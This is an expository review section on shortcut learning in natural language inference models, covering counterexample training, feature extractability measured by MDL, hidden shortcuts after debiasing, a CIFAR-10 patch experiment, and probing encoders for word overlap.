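Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, tested whether counterexamples teach a model the intended feature or only discourage it from using the shortcut. They trained a small neural network from scratch to classify sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2. The intended feature, which always determined the label, varied between experiments. In one, it was whether the sequence began with a repeated number. The table shows the four possible kinds of example, using shortened sequences.

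| Features present | Sequence | Correct label | Equivalent in NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 7 2 31 | yes | Entailed pair with full overlap |
| Shortcut only | 7 31 2 9 | no | Non-entailed pair with full overlap |
| Intended feature only | 7 7 31 9 | yes | Entailed pair with little overlap |
| Neither | 7 31 9 4 | no | Non-entailed pair with little overlap |

The initial training set had 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither, so the shortcut always worked. The researchers then added as many as 100,000 sequences of each of the other two kinds, which had only one feature or only the other, in every combination, and trained 1,191 models in all.

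Adding shortcut-only examples, usually called counterexamples in this literature, to the training data clearly improved accuracy on other shortcut-only examples. Across all the experiments, it had no significant effect on accuracy on examples with only the intended feature. Small additions, up to about 1% of the training data, often improved accuracy on some kinds of examples and lowered it on others. Jha and colleagues interpret this as the model switching from one rule based on the number 2 to another.

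The hardest intended feature was whether any two neighbouring numbers were equal. Even when the training data had as many shortcut-only examples as examples with both features, the model generally didn't learn to rely on this feature unless it had also trained on many examples with only the intended feature. Its answers no longer depended on the number 2, but they depended only weakly on repeated numbers. When the training data had ten or fewer examples with only the intended feature, adding shortcut-only examples didn't change how well the model classified examples of that kind.

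Jha and colleagues point out that NLI has this imbalance. Templates can easily produce non-entailed pairs with full overlap, but people probably have to write the entailed pairs with little overlap, which HANS lacks. But these experiments used a small network without pretraining, and pretraining might make the intended feature much easier to learn.

### How easily a model can extract a feature

In a follow-up with pretrained models, *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to predict when a model will adopt the intended feature. They hypothesized that this depends on the combination of how many counterexamples the training data contain and how easily the model can extract the intended feature compared with the shortcut.

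They measured extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to communicate which examples have a feature to someone who already has the inputs. To estimate it, one trains a classifier on a small block of data, uses it to predict which examples in the next block have the feature, adds that block to the training data and repeats. Each wrong or uncertain prediction adds bits to the total, so a feature that a classifier learns quickly and accurately has a low MDL. The ratio MDL(shortcut)/MDL(intended feature) is high when the intended feature is easy to extract compared with the shortcut.

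They first repeated the number experiments, replacing some of the training data with shortcut-only examples. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the model made no errors once 0.1% of the data were counterexamples. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was only about 0.001, and the model failed to learn that this feature alone determined the label, even when counterexamples made up a large share of the data.

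They then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 to judge whether sentences were grammatical. In one task, the intended feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features, while the same sentence with "wounds" has only the shortcut. For each of 20 such combinations of intended feature and shortcut, the researchers found the lowest share of counterexamples at which the model scored almost perfectly.

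The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The rank correlation between the MDL ratio and the required share of counterexamples was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Models could learn the intended feature without any counterexamples when it was easier to extract than the shortcut. The researchers did not test whether making a feature easier to extract would cause a model to use it.

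This could explain why Min and colleagues' swapped pairs taught BERT to reject simple swaps of subject and object but did little for passives. If BERT can extract roles more easily from active sentences than from passive ones, it would need fewer counterexamples for the active ones. Lovering and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes recovered such roles from BERT's vectors with more than 90% accuracy, but on their account the model must also be able to extract the roles about as easily as it can detect matching words. They did not measure the MDL of either feature on MNLI, so this explanation is untested.

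Their language experiments included no sentences with only the intended feature, in either training or test sets, because such sentences were often hard to generate. A model that answered "grammatical" only when both the intended feature and the shortcut were present would therefore have scored perfectly while still using the shortcut, like the earlier NLI head that adds o and m. The number experiments did test examples with only the intended feature, and the models made many errors on them when that feature was hard to extract.

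Image models have a similar bias. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes a 2020 study by Hermann and Lampinen in which two image features predicted the label equally well. The models usually favoured the feature that was easier to decode before training. They sometimes favoured an easier feature over a harder one that predicted the label better.

### Switching from a known shortcut to a hidden one

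A dataset can contain several shortcuts, and developers may know about only some of them. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, planted two shortcuts in each of six tasks and tried to stop BERT from using one of them, which they called the targeted shortcut. The other was hidden, so the training method had no information about it.

Three of the tasks used pairs of number sequences, and the other three used pairs of English sentences.

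- Greater number: is the first number of one sequence larger than the first number of the other?
- Sums: is the sum of the first five numbers larger in one sequence than in the other?
- Factorization: is the sum of either sequence's first five numbers divisible by 7, 11 or 13?
- Lexical inference: are two words synonyms or antonyms?
- Logical inference: does a list of names satisfy a statement with "and" and "or"?
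- Commonsense inference: does a pronoun refer to the person named in the hypothesis?

In the lexical task, one premise was "What the group hate most is the sickness", and its hypothesis replaced "sickness" with "illness". For the targeted shortcut, the researchers changed "hate" to "like" in some entailed pairs and to "love" in some non-entailed ones. For the hidden shortcut, they began each sentence with "What we think" or "What we believe", using the same opening for both sentences in an entailed pair and different openings in a non-entailed pair. The hidden shortcut was therefore a kind of word overlap, and in the other five tasks it also depended on which words or numbers matched.

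The experiments compared ordinary training with three kinds of model-based debiasing. Example reweighting gives less weight to examples that the targeted shortcut already gets right. Product of experts combines the model's predictions with those of a shortcut-based model during training, so the main model gains little by learning the same shortcut. Confidence regularization trains the model to be less certain on examples where the shortcut works. All three methods change how much the model learns from existing examples, without adding counterexamples.

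The researchers measured reliance as the share of cases in which BERT's answer matched the shortcut's. They made the shortcuts independent of each other and of the correct answer, so 0.5 means no reliance and 1 means the shortcut fully determines BERT's answer. The table shows the results for reweighting, averaged over five runs. The last two columns give accuracy on examples with neither shortcut.

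| Task | Targeted shortcut, ordinary training | Targeted shortcut, reweighting | Hidden shortcut, ordinary training | Hidden shortcut, reweighting | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 0.986 | 0.501 | 0.534 | 0.590 | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Sums | 0.978 | 0.499 | 0.606 | 0.904 | 83.0% | 80.1% |
| Factorization | 0.979 | 0.501 | 0.687 | 0.995 | 49.9% | 49.9% |
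| Lexical inference | 0.902 | 0.486 | 0.750 | 0.999 | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| Logical inference | 0.847 | 0.492 | 0.637 | 0.904 | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Commonsense inference | 0.924 | 0.474 | 0.727 | 1.000 | 50.2% | 51.1% |

Reweighting removed nearly all reliance on the targeted shortcut, but reliance on the hidden shortcut rose in every task. On lexical inference, it rose from 0.750 to 0.999, while accuracy without shortcuts hardly changed. Testing only for the targeted shortcut would have made reweighting look like a complete success.

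Product of experts had much the same effect, raising reliance on the hidden shortcut in all six tasks. Confidence regularization raised it in three tasks and lowered it in the other three. But it removed the targeted shortcut less consistently, with reliance scores from 0.42 to 0.68.

A model that can solve a task may still follow a shortcut when one is available. On logical inference, BERT got 99.7% of the examples without shortcuts right after reweighting, so it had clearly learned the task. But when the hidden shortcut was present, its answers still matched the shortcut 90% of the time.

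Even without a hidden shortcut, removing the targeted one doesn't help much if the model can't learn the task from the data it has. In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues planted only the targeted shortcut, so BERT had no other one to switch to. Reweighting raised accuracy on the greater number task from 86.7% to 95.5% but lowered it on sums, lexical inference and logical inference. On factorization and commonsense inference, BERT stayed close to 50% with every method.

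The researchers also repeated the main comparison on the three language tasks with DeBERTa-large, a newer and larger model, and it behaved in largely the same way. They acknowledge that real datasets may contain many more than two shortcuts, most of them unknown.

Counterexample training could have the same problem, depending on which shortcuts the counterexamples contradict. If they contradict only exact word overlap, a model can switch to similarity of meaning, as BERT may have done when Delbari and Pilehvar balanced MNLI's labels. Swapping a subject and object is a better test because the correct label changes while the sentences stay similar in wording and topic, so each such counterexample gives evidence against both shortcuts.

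Another approach, invariant risk minimization, looks for features that predict the label equally well in several datasets, or environments. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted shortcuts in text in three ways and found that the method rejected them, even when the environments differed little and the labels became noisier. Ordinary MNLI pairs and a set of counterexamples could in principle serve as two environments, since overlap predicts entailment in the first but not in the second. Standard counterexample training mixes the two and doesn't use this difference.

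### Counterexamples to a patch in images

In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested counterexamples more directly, using images. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. After some ordinary training, they added a faint 4 × 4 pixel patch to the lower right corner of every training image of a car, so that the patch became a shortcut for "automobile".

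Adding the patch to 9,000 test images of things other than cars changed the model's answer for 33.5% of them, compared with 1.2% for the same model before it had trained on patched cars. Because the patch doesn't alter what a photograph shows, every such change counts as use of the shortcut in the sense defined earlier.

The researchers then trained the model further on small sets of images. About half of each set showed other objects with the patch, labeled correctly, and the rest showed cars without it. A control model received the same images without patches. The table gives the share of test images for which adding the patch still changed the answer, calculated from the reported reductions.

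| Images in the added set | With counterexamples | Same images without patches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| 50 | 10.1% | 24.8% |
| 200 | 5.8% | 25.7% |

The control shows that further training alone accounts for some of the improvement, but the counterexamples had a substantial effect of their own. With 50 images, the model's accuracy on cars also rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. But the model still used the patch. Even with 200 images, adding the patch changed its answer almost five times as often as it changed the clean model's.

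This supports the idea that counterexamples can reduce a model's use of a shortcut, and not only change its answers on a challenge set. But the patch was an easier case than word overlap in several ways. It had no meaning, so the model lost nothing by ignoring it, whereas a good NLI model needs to know which words in the premise and hypothesis correspond. The researchers also knew exactly what the shortcut was and tested the model with the same patch they had used in the counterexamples.

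The added images were ordinary photographs apart from the patch. They had no template vocabulary or similar marker, so the model had no obvious exception rule to learn. They also included cars without the patch, the equivalent of entailed pairs with little overlap. Jha and colleagues found such pairs important, but template-made NLI data usually lack them. A closer equivalent in NLI would add both kinds of pair, written in the same style as the ordinary training data, and measure how often changing only the overlap changes the model's answer.

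## Probing experiments: can word overlap still be read from the model?

A model can stop using word overlap to choose its answers while its encoder still represents it. To test this, researchers train a probe to predict from the encoder's frozen vectors whether every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Probes can usually predict this more easily from models trained with model-based debiasing than from ordinary models. There seems to be no equivalent experiment for counterexample training. Even a model that reasons correctly may need to represent word overlap.

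### Building a probe for overlap

Mendelson and Belinkov built their overlap probe from MNLI's sentence pairs. They kept every pair with full overlap and added an equal number without it. By their count, about 9,271 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs have full overlap, so without this balancing, a probe that always predicted "no full overlap" would be right about 98% of the time.

They then removed the classifier head from a fine-tuned BERT, ran the pairs through the frozen encoder and kept the vector that the head would have received. The probe is linear, meaning it multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. They trained it on 18,542 pairs and tested it on 464 others. They trained a second probe, for subsequences, on 5,432 pairs. MNLI had too few examples of complete clauses and phrases to train a third.

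Such a probe can partly infer overlap from the NLI label. About 89% of the full-overlap pairs in McCoy and colleagues' count were entailed, compared with roughly a third of other pairs. A probe that could detect only whether a pair is entailed would therefore get about 78% of the balanced pairs right. Mendelson and Belinkov also ran the probes on pairs with a single NLI label and found the same trends, so the label does not explain their results.

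### Control tasks

A probe's accuracy depends on both the probe and the encoder. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from vectors that preserve the whole input. Such a probe's success doesn't show that the encoder has organised the information usefully.

Hewitt and Liang studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they created a control task by randomly assigning each word one of 45 tags. A word kept the same tag wherever it appeared, so a probe could learn the control task only by memorising the tags. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

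| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score equally well on the real task, but the largest can memorise nearly everything. Comparing vectors by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which ones look better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Comparing a model before and after debiasing by probe accuracy alone could be misleading for the same reason.

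*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike natural language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one tag in a control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task can come only from the probe. For example, vectors that make each word easy to identify also make its random tag easier to learn.

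Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to vectors from the step-by-step reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Because a vector's position in the reasoning partly predicts its label, one control shuffles the labels among vectors at the same position. If the real probe outperforms this control, the difference must come from something other than position.

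The original control task doesn't suit overlap, because overlap is a property of a sentence pair and pairs rarely recur. If each pair had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new pairs. One could shuffle the overlap labels among pairs with the same NLI label to measure how much a probe reads beyond entailment. Mendelson and Belinkov instead measured how quickly the probe learns.

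### Minimum description length and compression

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed the measure that Lovering and colleagues later used to compare shortcuts with intended features. It counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors.

Without a probe, sending n labels with K possible values takes

L_uniform = n × log₂ K

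bits. With a probe, the sender transmits the labels in blocks and retrains the probe after each one. The first block, of t₁ labels, costs the full amount. Every later label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the latest probe gives it, so the total is

L_online = t₁ × log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | vector)

where the sum covers every label after the first block. The compression is L_uniform / L_online. A value of 1 means that the probe saves nothing, and higher values mean that the property is easier to extract.

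Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, half with full overlap. Sending their labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. The table shows how many bits it might take with probes on two encoders.

| Block | Bits with encoder A | Bits with encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 pairs | 100 | 100 |
| Next 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Next 300 | 75 | 210 |
| Last 500 | 75 | 75 |
| Total | 300 | 475 |
| Compression | 3.3 | 2.1 |

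In the second block, the probe on encoder A gives the correct label a probability of about 0.71, a loss of half a bit per pair. The probe on encoder B gives it only about 0.54. By the last block, both probes give it about 0.90 and would probably have similar accuracy. However, the probe on A reached that probability with far fewer examples.

Voita and Titov found that a probe's accuracy could be badly misleading in cases where its compression was not. On ELMo's lowest layer, their probe correctly predicted 96.3% of Hewitt and Liang's random tags but only 93.7% of the real parts of speech. Compression was 29.5 for the real task and 16.9 for the random one, so the probe had learned the real task from much less data.

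The size of the first block limits compression. Mendelson and Belinkov sent the first 2% of labels without a probe, so even a probe that predicted every later label perfectly would reach a compression of only 50. The number of pairs also affects compression, because early mistakes add fewer bits per label in a larger dataset. Compression values on SNLI and MNLI are therefore not directly comparable.

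### Two ways of discouraging the shortcut

Mendelson and Belinkov compared ordinary BERT with eight versions trained on the same MNLI data using model-based debiasing, which relies on a weak model likely to follow shortcuts. Some weak models took overlap features as input, such as whether all the words match. Others were either a full-size BERT trained on only 2,000 examples or TinyBERT, a much smaller model with 4.4 million parameters.

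One method, debiased focal loss, gives each training example a weight that depends on the weak model:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ (1 − p_b)^γ × log p_m

Here p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the weak model and the main model give to the correct label, N is the number of examples, and γ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose γ is 2 and the weak model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 whenever all the words match. An entailed pair with full overlap then has a weight of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, while a non-entailed pair with full overlap has a weight of (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, which is 81 times as large.

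The other main method, product of experts, combines the predictions of the two models during training:

p = softmax(log p_b + log p_m)

Here, p_b and p_m are each model's probabilities for all the labels. If the main model gives two labels equal probability, the combined prediction is the weak model's. For the entailed pair, the combination already gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, so training on that pair changes the main model little. For the non-entailed pair, it gives the correct label only 0.1, so the main model receives a much larger correction. After training, the main model makes predictions alone.

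One of the eight versions used confidence regularization, which Ravichander and colleagues also tested.

### Overlap after model-based debiasing

The table gives averages over five training runs on MNLI. The HANS columns show accuracy on non-entailed pairs only, first for the lexical overlap type and then for the subsequence type. "Joint" means the weak and main models trained at the same time.

| Model | Overlap compression | Overlap probe accuracy | HANS, lexical overlap | Subsequence compression | HANS, subsequence |
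|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | 77.4% | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Focal loss, overlap features, joint | 4.0 | 92.6% | 67.4% | 4.4 | 28.4% |
| Product of experts, overlap features, joint | 4.0 | 91.7% | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Confidence regularization, small sample | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
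| Focal loss, small sample | 4.1 | 92.2% | 57.1% | 3.9 | 38.4% |
| Focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 4.6 | 45.9% |
| Focal loss, TinyBERT, joint | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT, joint | 4.2 | 92.0% | 73.1% | 4.3 | 27.2% |

Pretrained BERT already represents overlap to some extent, although Rajaee and colleagues found that it has no bias towards either label before fine-tuning. So a property can be decodable before a model has learned to use it for the task. Ordinary fine-tuning made overlap much easier to decode, and all eight debiased versions raised compression further while also scoring better on HANS. Encoding the 18,542 overlap labels took about 5,800 bits with the ordinary model and 3,800 with the debiased version that had the highest compression.

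The probe's accuracy rose by only two to five points. With 464 test pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 90% is about 1.4 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Most of the changes in compression are clearer, though the smallest, from 3.2 to 3.6, is not much larger than the variation between training runs.

The methods themselves may explain part of the increase. During training with product of experts, for example, the weak model pushes the combined answer towards "entailment" when all the words match. Where this push is too strong, the main model has to counteract it, which requires detecting that the words match.

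### How strong is the link between better answers and readable overlap?

Mendelson and Belinkov claim more broadly that the more successful a debiasing method is, the easier it makes it to read the shortcut from the model. They correlated each debiased model's improvement on a challenge set with its compression. In addition to the two overlap probes, they used a probe for negation words in the hypothesis, a shortcut associated with contradiction. They also included FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

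| Shortcut | Dataset | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | MNLI | 8 | 0.358 |
| Overlap | SNLI | 7 | 0.752 |
| Subsequence | MNLI | 8 | 0.626 |
| Subsequence | SNLI | 7 | 0.672 |
| Negation words | MNLI | 7 | −0.257 |
| Negation words | SNLI | 6 | 0.757 |
| Negation words | FEVER | 7 | 0.289 |

Six of the seven correlations are positive, but each is based on only seven or eight models. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 with eight models and about 0.754 with seven. None of these correlations reaches its threshold. The evidence that overlap is easier to read from debiased models than from ordinary ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is easiest to read from the best-debiased models.

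On SNLI, ordinary fine-tuning gave an overlap compression of 4.6, and most debiased versions raised it to between 4.9 and 5.8. But confidence regularization lowered it to 4.2, and focal loss with TinyBERT lowered it to 4.1. These two models still got 62.0% and 55.7% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS right, up from 48.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, so a model can improve on these pairs without overlap becoming easier to read from it.

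The reverse also happens. On MNLI, three debiased models were slightly less accurate than ordinary BERT on pairs chosen to defeat hypothesis-only cues, but negation words were easier to read from their vectors than from ordinary BERT's (compression of 2.68 to 2.85, compared with 2.42).

In a more controlled test, Mendelson and Belinkov varied only γ, the strength of debiasing. They trained models with focal loss at γ = 1, 2, 3 and 4, using TinyBERT as the weak model each time. Compression rose with γ for both overlap and subsequences. This is better evidence that debiasing itself makes overlap more readable than one could get by comparing eight different training setups.

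Debiasing made word overlap easier to read from the vectors, raising average compression by about a third, but most other properties did not show a similar increase. Mendelson and Belinkov probed the MNLI models for nine other properties, such as tense and whether the subject is singular or plural. For eight of them, average compression was at most 7% higher than in the ordinary model. Compression for the ninth, sentence length, rose from 1.49 to 2.24, but the ordinary model's result varied greatly between runs.

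How much the models improved overall is less certain, because Mendelson and Belinkov report results only for the non-entailment half of HANS. When Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT with product of experts, its accuracy on that half rose from 29.3% to 62.2%, but its accuracy on the entailment half fell from 98.5% to 71.6%. The overall score rose by only three points. The main change in some of the models Mendelson and Belinkov probed may likewise have been that they answered "entailment" less often.

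### A method that made overlap harder to read

*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2022) repeated the overlap probe on models trained with three existing debiasing methods and a new one, debiasing contrastive learning. The existing methods again made overlap easier to read from the model, while the new method made it harder.

| Training on MNLI | Overlap compression | Probe accuracy | MNLI | HANS overall |
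|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.29 | 88.8% | 84.2% | 61.2% |
| Example reweighting | 3.68 | 90.4% | 82.6% | 66.2% |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 92.4% | 81.6% | 67.3% |
| Confidence regularization | 4.34 | 93.3% | 84.2% | 64.9% |
| Debiasing contrastive learning | 2.79 | 85.4% | 84.2% | 68.3% |

Contrastive learning adjusts the distances between vectors. Lyu and colleagues pull each training pair's vector towards those of pairs with the same label but the most different shortcut features. They push it away from the vector of a pair that has a different label but that the weak model represents most similarly. The vectors of two pairs with full overlap, one entailed and one not, should therefore end up further apart.

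The method pulls together examples chosen from the pairs that the weak model confidently gets wrong, and it also repeats these pairs in the training data. They probably include natural counterexamples to the overlap shortcut, which would make the repetition partly a form of counterexample training. But Lyu and colleagues did not probe a model trained on the repeated pairs alone, so it isn't clear whether the repetition or the contrastive method made overlap harder to read from the model.

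On SNLI, the method made word overlap harder to read from the model, lowering compression from 4.39 to 3.14, while accuracy on a challenge set of reordered sentences rose from 72.7% to 86.4%. This suggests that a model's behaviour can improve without the shortcut becoming easier to read. On MNLI, however, the probe still got more than 85% of pairs right, so the method fell well short of removing word overlap from the model's representations.

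### Balanced data and the missing experiment

Mendelson and Belinkov state that all their experiments "tested model-based debiasing", and none of their models were trained on added counterexamples. A brief search found no study that probed for overlap itself after counterexample training, although one may exist. The experiment would be fairly simple, since it only requires applying Mendelson and Belinkov's probe to models like those that Min and colleagues trained on examples with swapped subjects and objects.

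The closest evidence comes from Joshi and colleagues, who discarded MNLI pairs until the three labels were equally common among pairs with high overlap, and likewise among pairs with low overlap. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the remaining pairs. As a comparison, they planted a meaningless shortcut by adding "!!" to the end of a quarter of the hypotheses, 90% of which were labeled "neutral", and balanced the labels for that shortcut too.

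| Training | Overlap compression | "!!" compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced labels | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

Balancing made the punctuation much harder to extract but had almost no effect on how easily overlap could be read from the model. Joshi and colleagues argue that encoding "!!" no longer helps the model once the punctuation stops predicting the label, whereas overlap remains useful in combination with other information, even when it predicts nothing by itself.

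Balancing didn't make the model equally good at all levels of overlap, either. When RoBERTa-large was trained only on high-overlap pairs with balanced labels, it did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailed ones. Recognising those can require general knowledge, for example that northern Canada is cold.

If counterexample training works like balancing, word overlap should stay about as readable as before. But unlike discarding pairs, adding counterexamples also gives the model new information about word order, so its effect on the vectors could be different. Mendelson and Belinkov trained their models on the original data with a different loss, so their results do not settle the question, although Joshi and colleagues describe the models as trained on balanced data.

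### Training an encoder against a second classifier

Some researchers have tried to remove unwanted information directly, by training the encoder against a classifier that predicts this information from the encoder's vectors. They usually test the result by freezing the encoder and training a new classifier on its vectors.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried to remove information such as age and gender from a model's representations of tweets, but new classifiers could still recover it. Belinkov and colleagues tried to remove hypothesis-only cues from a model trained on SNLI, and those cues could also still be recovered. On a set of SNLI pairs selected to lack such cues, their model scored 66.3%, slightly worse than the 68.0% from ordinary training.

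Belinkov and colleagues also tried replacing some premises with random ones and penalising the hypothesis encoder when the model still predicted the original label. With strong settings, this hid the cues better, and a new classifier did worse on the resulting vectors than on those from an untrained encoder. But even with the settings that worked best for NLI, accuracy on SNLI fell from 84.2% to 78.3%, so the encoder had probably lost useful information too.

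One opposing classifier may look for the cues in only one way. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, therefore trained the encoder against as many as 20 at once. They minimised

(1 − λ) × L_NLI − (λ/n) × Σ L_i

where L_NLI is the error on the NLI task, L_i is the error of opposing classifier i, n is the number of opposing classifiers, and λ controls how much the encoder prioritises defeating them. Each opposing classifier meanwhile tried to reduce its own error. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained 20 new linear classifiers on the hypothesis vectors. The table shows the best accuracy among them, for vectors of different lengths. Guessing the most common label gives about 34%.

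| Opposing classifiers | 256 numbers | 512 numbers | 1,024 numbers | 2,048 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| One | 44% | 52% | 58% | 62% |
| Five | 42% | 45% | 53% | 58% |
| Ten | 43% | 44% | 52% | 57% |
| Twenty | 44% | 44% | 52% | 53% |

Training against several classifiers hid much more information than training against one, particularly in longer vectors, but the new classifiers always did better than guessing. Models trained against 20 classifiers also did somewhat better on other data. On the SNLI pairs selected to lack hypothesis cues, they were 1.6 points more accurate than models trained the ordinary way, a statistically significant difference.

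A more flexible probe could still recover most of the hidden information. After training with 2,048-number vectors against ten linear classifiers, a new linear classifier scored 56%, but one with extra layers scored 66%, as high as the linear classifiers in the table scored when the model was trained without opposing classifiers. With 512-number vectors and five opposing classifiers, the linear probe scored 44% and the flexible one 66%. When the opposing classifiers also had extra layers, the flexible probe scored 62% and 60%.

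If one kind of probe cannot detect a shortcut, that is therefore weak evidence that the encoder has discarded it. The same caution applies to debiasing contrastive learning, because Lyu and colleagues used Mendelson and Belinkov's method for all their probes and did not try more flexible ones. None of these three removal studies targeted word overlap, which may be harder to remove because it depends on the relation between the two sentences, and an NLI model is supposed to judge that relation.

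### A hidden shortcut or necessary information?

If overlap can still be read from the model, debiasing may have hidden the shortcut without removing it. The head would have learned to give overlap less influence while the information stayed in the model, so later training on ordinary data could bring the old behaviour back. Mendelson and Belinkov raise a similar concern about social bias, citing earlier work in which "debiased" word vectors still contained gender information. The γ experiment fits this interpretation, since stronger pressure on the model's answers made overlap more readable.

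Alternatively, a competent model may need to represent overlap, as Joshi and colleagues argue. They estimated how often overlap affects the correct label by replacing overlapping words in 20 examples and relabelling them by hand. The label changed in about 70% of the examples, compared with none when they changed the punctuation.

They also tested the idea on artificial sequences of ten numbers, where the shortcut was the presence of a 2. In one task, the label depended only on whether the first two numbers matched. In the other, the label was "yes" if either the first two numbers matched or the sequence contained a 2, but not both. When the researchers removed the correlation between the shortcut and the label, the presence of a 2 became harder to read from the network in the first task but stayed easy to read in the second, where the label depended on it.

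Their experiment on removing overlap from RoBERTa-large is less conclusive. They repeatedly found a direction in the model's vectors from which a linear classifier could read overlap, and deleted it. After about 300 rounds, overlap was much harder to read, and accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap had dropped sharply. But the vectors had only 1,024 dimensions, so 300 deletions could have destroyed a lot of other information. Deleting the punctuation shortcut did not significantly affect accuracy, which suggests the drop was at least partly specific to overlap.

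The disagreement is partly about what makes a feature a shortcut. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes two definitions of a spurious feature. Under the first, which Gardner and colleagues use, a feature is spurious if it predicts the label by itself. Under the second, it is spurious if its correlation with the label has no direct causal explanation. Overlap in MNLI fits the first definition but not clearly the second, because changing which words match often changes what follows from the premise.

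A good model has to represent which words correspond in meaning, but the overlap probe tests only for exact matches. Testing the probe on pairs in which synonyms replace some of the matching words could separate the two kinds of information. If the probe still predicted full overlap, it would probably be relying on matches in meaning. If it predicted lower overlap, the encoder would also be recording exact word matches, which a model needs much less.

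Overall, the evidence seems to favor the explanation that models need overlap information, mainly because balancing the data made a meaningless shortcut much harder to read from the model but left overlap almost as easy to read as before. This doesn't show that the debiased models use overlap correctly, because a probe would succeed both on a model that needs overlap to interpret word order and on one that still treats it as a reason to answer "entailment". Telling the two apart requires checking whether the vectors also contain the correct answer, and whether the model's answer changes when overlap changes but the correct label does not.

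## Probing experiments: can the correct answer be read from the model?

A probe can also be trained to predict the correct NLI label instead of the shortcut. If it can tell the entailed pairs in HANS from the non-entailed ones, the encoder's vectors contain the information the model needs, even if the classification head gives the wrong answers. Two papers from 2025 report such probes. In one, a probe could predict the label almost perfectly from a BERT model that had never trained on added counterexamples. The other seems to be the most direct test of how counterexample training affects the vectors, and its two probes gave different results.

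### What a gap between MNLI and HANS means

A label probe can rely partly on word overlap on MNLI but not on HANS, where every pair has full overlap. A probe trained and tested on HANS has to use something else, such as word order or the sentence pattern. If it does much worse than a probe trained and tested on MNLI, the correct answer is harder to read from the vectors when overlap doesn't help.

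*Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning* (Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux, 2025) uses this gap to measure how much a model relies on the three HANS heuristics. The measure is indirect because the two datasets also differ in vocabulary, sentence length and variety. A small gap also doesn't show that the model answers HANS correctly, because the probe is trained on HANS labels and the model's own head may not have been.

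### Contrast-Consistent Search

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux used two probes, logistic regression, which is a linear probe trained on the correct labels, and Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which is trained without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues designed CCS to find out whether a model represents a statement as true, regardless of what the model outputs (*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, 2022). CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question.

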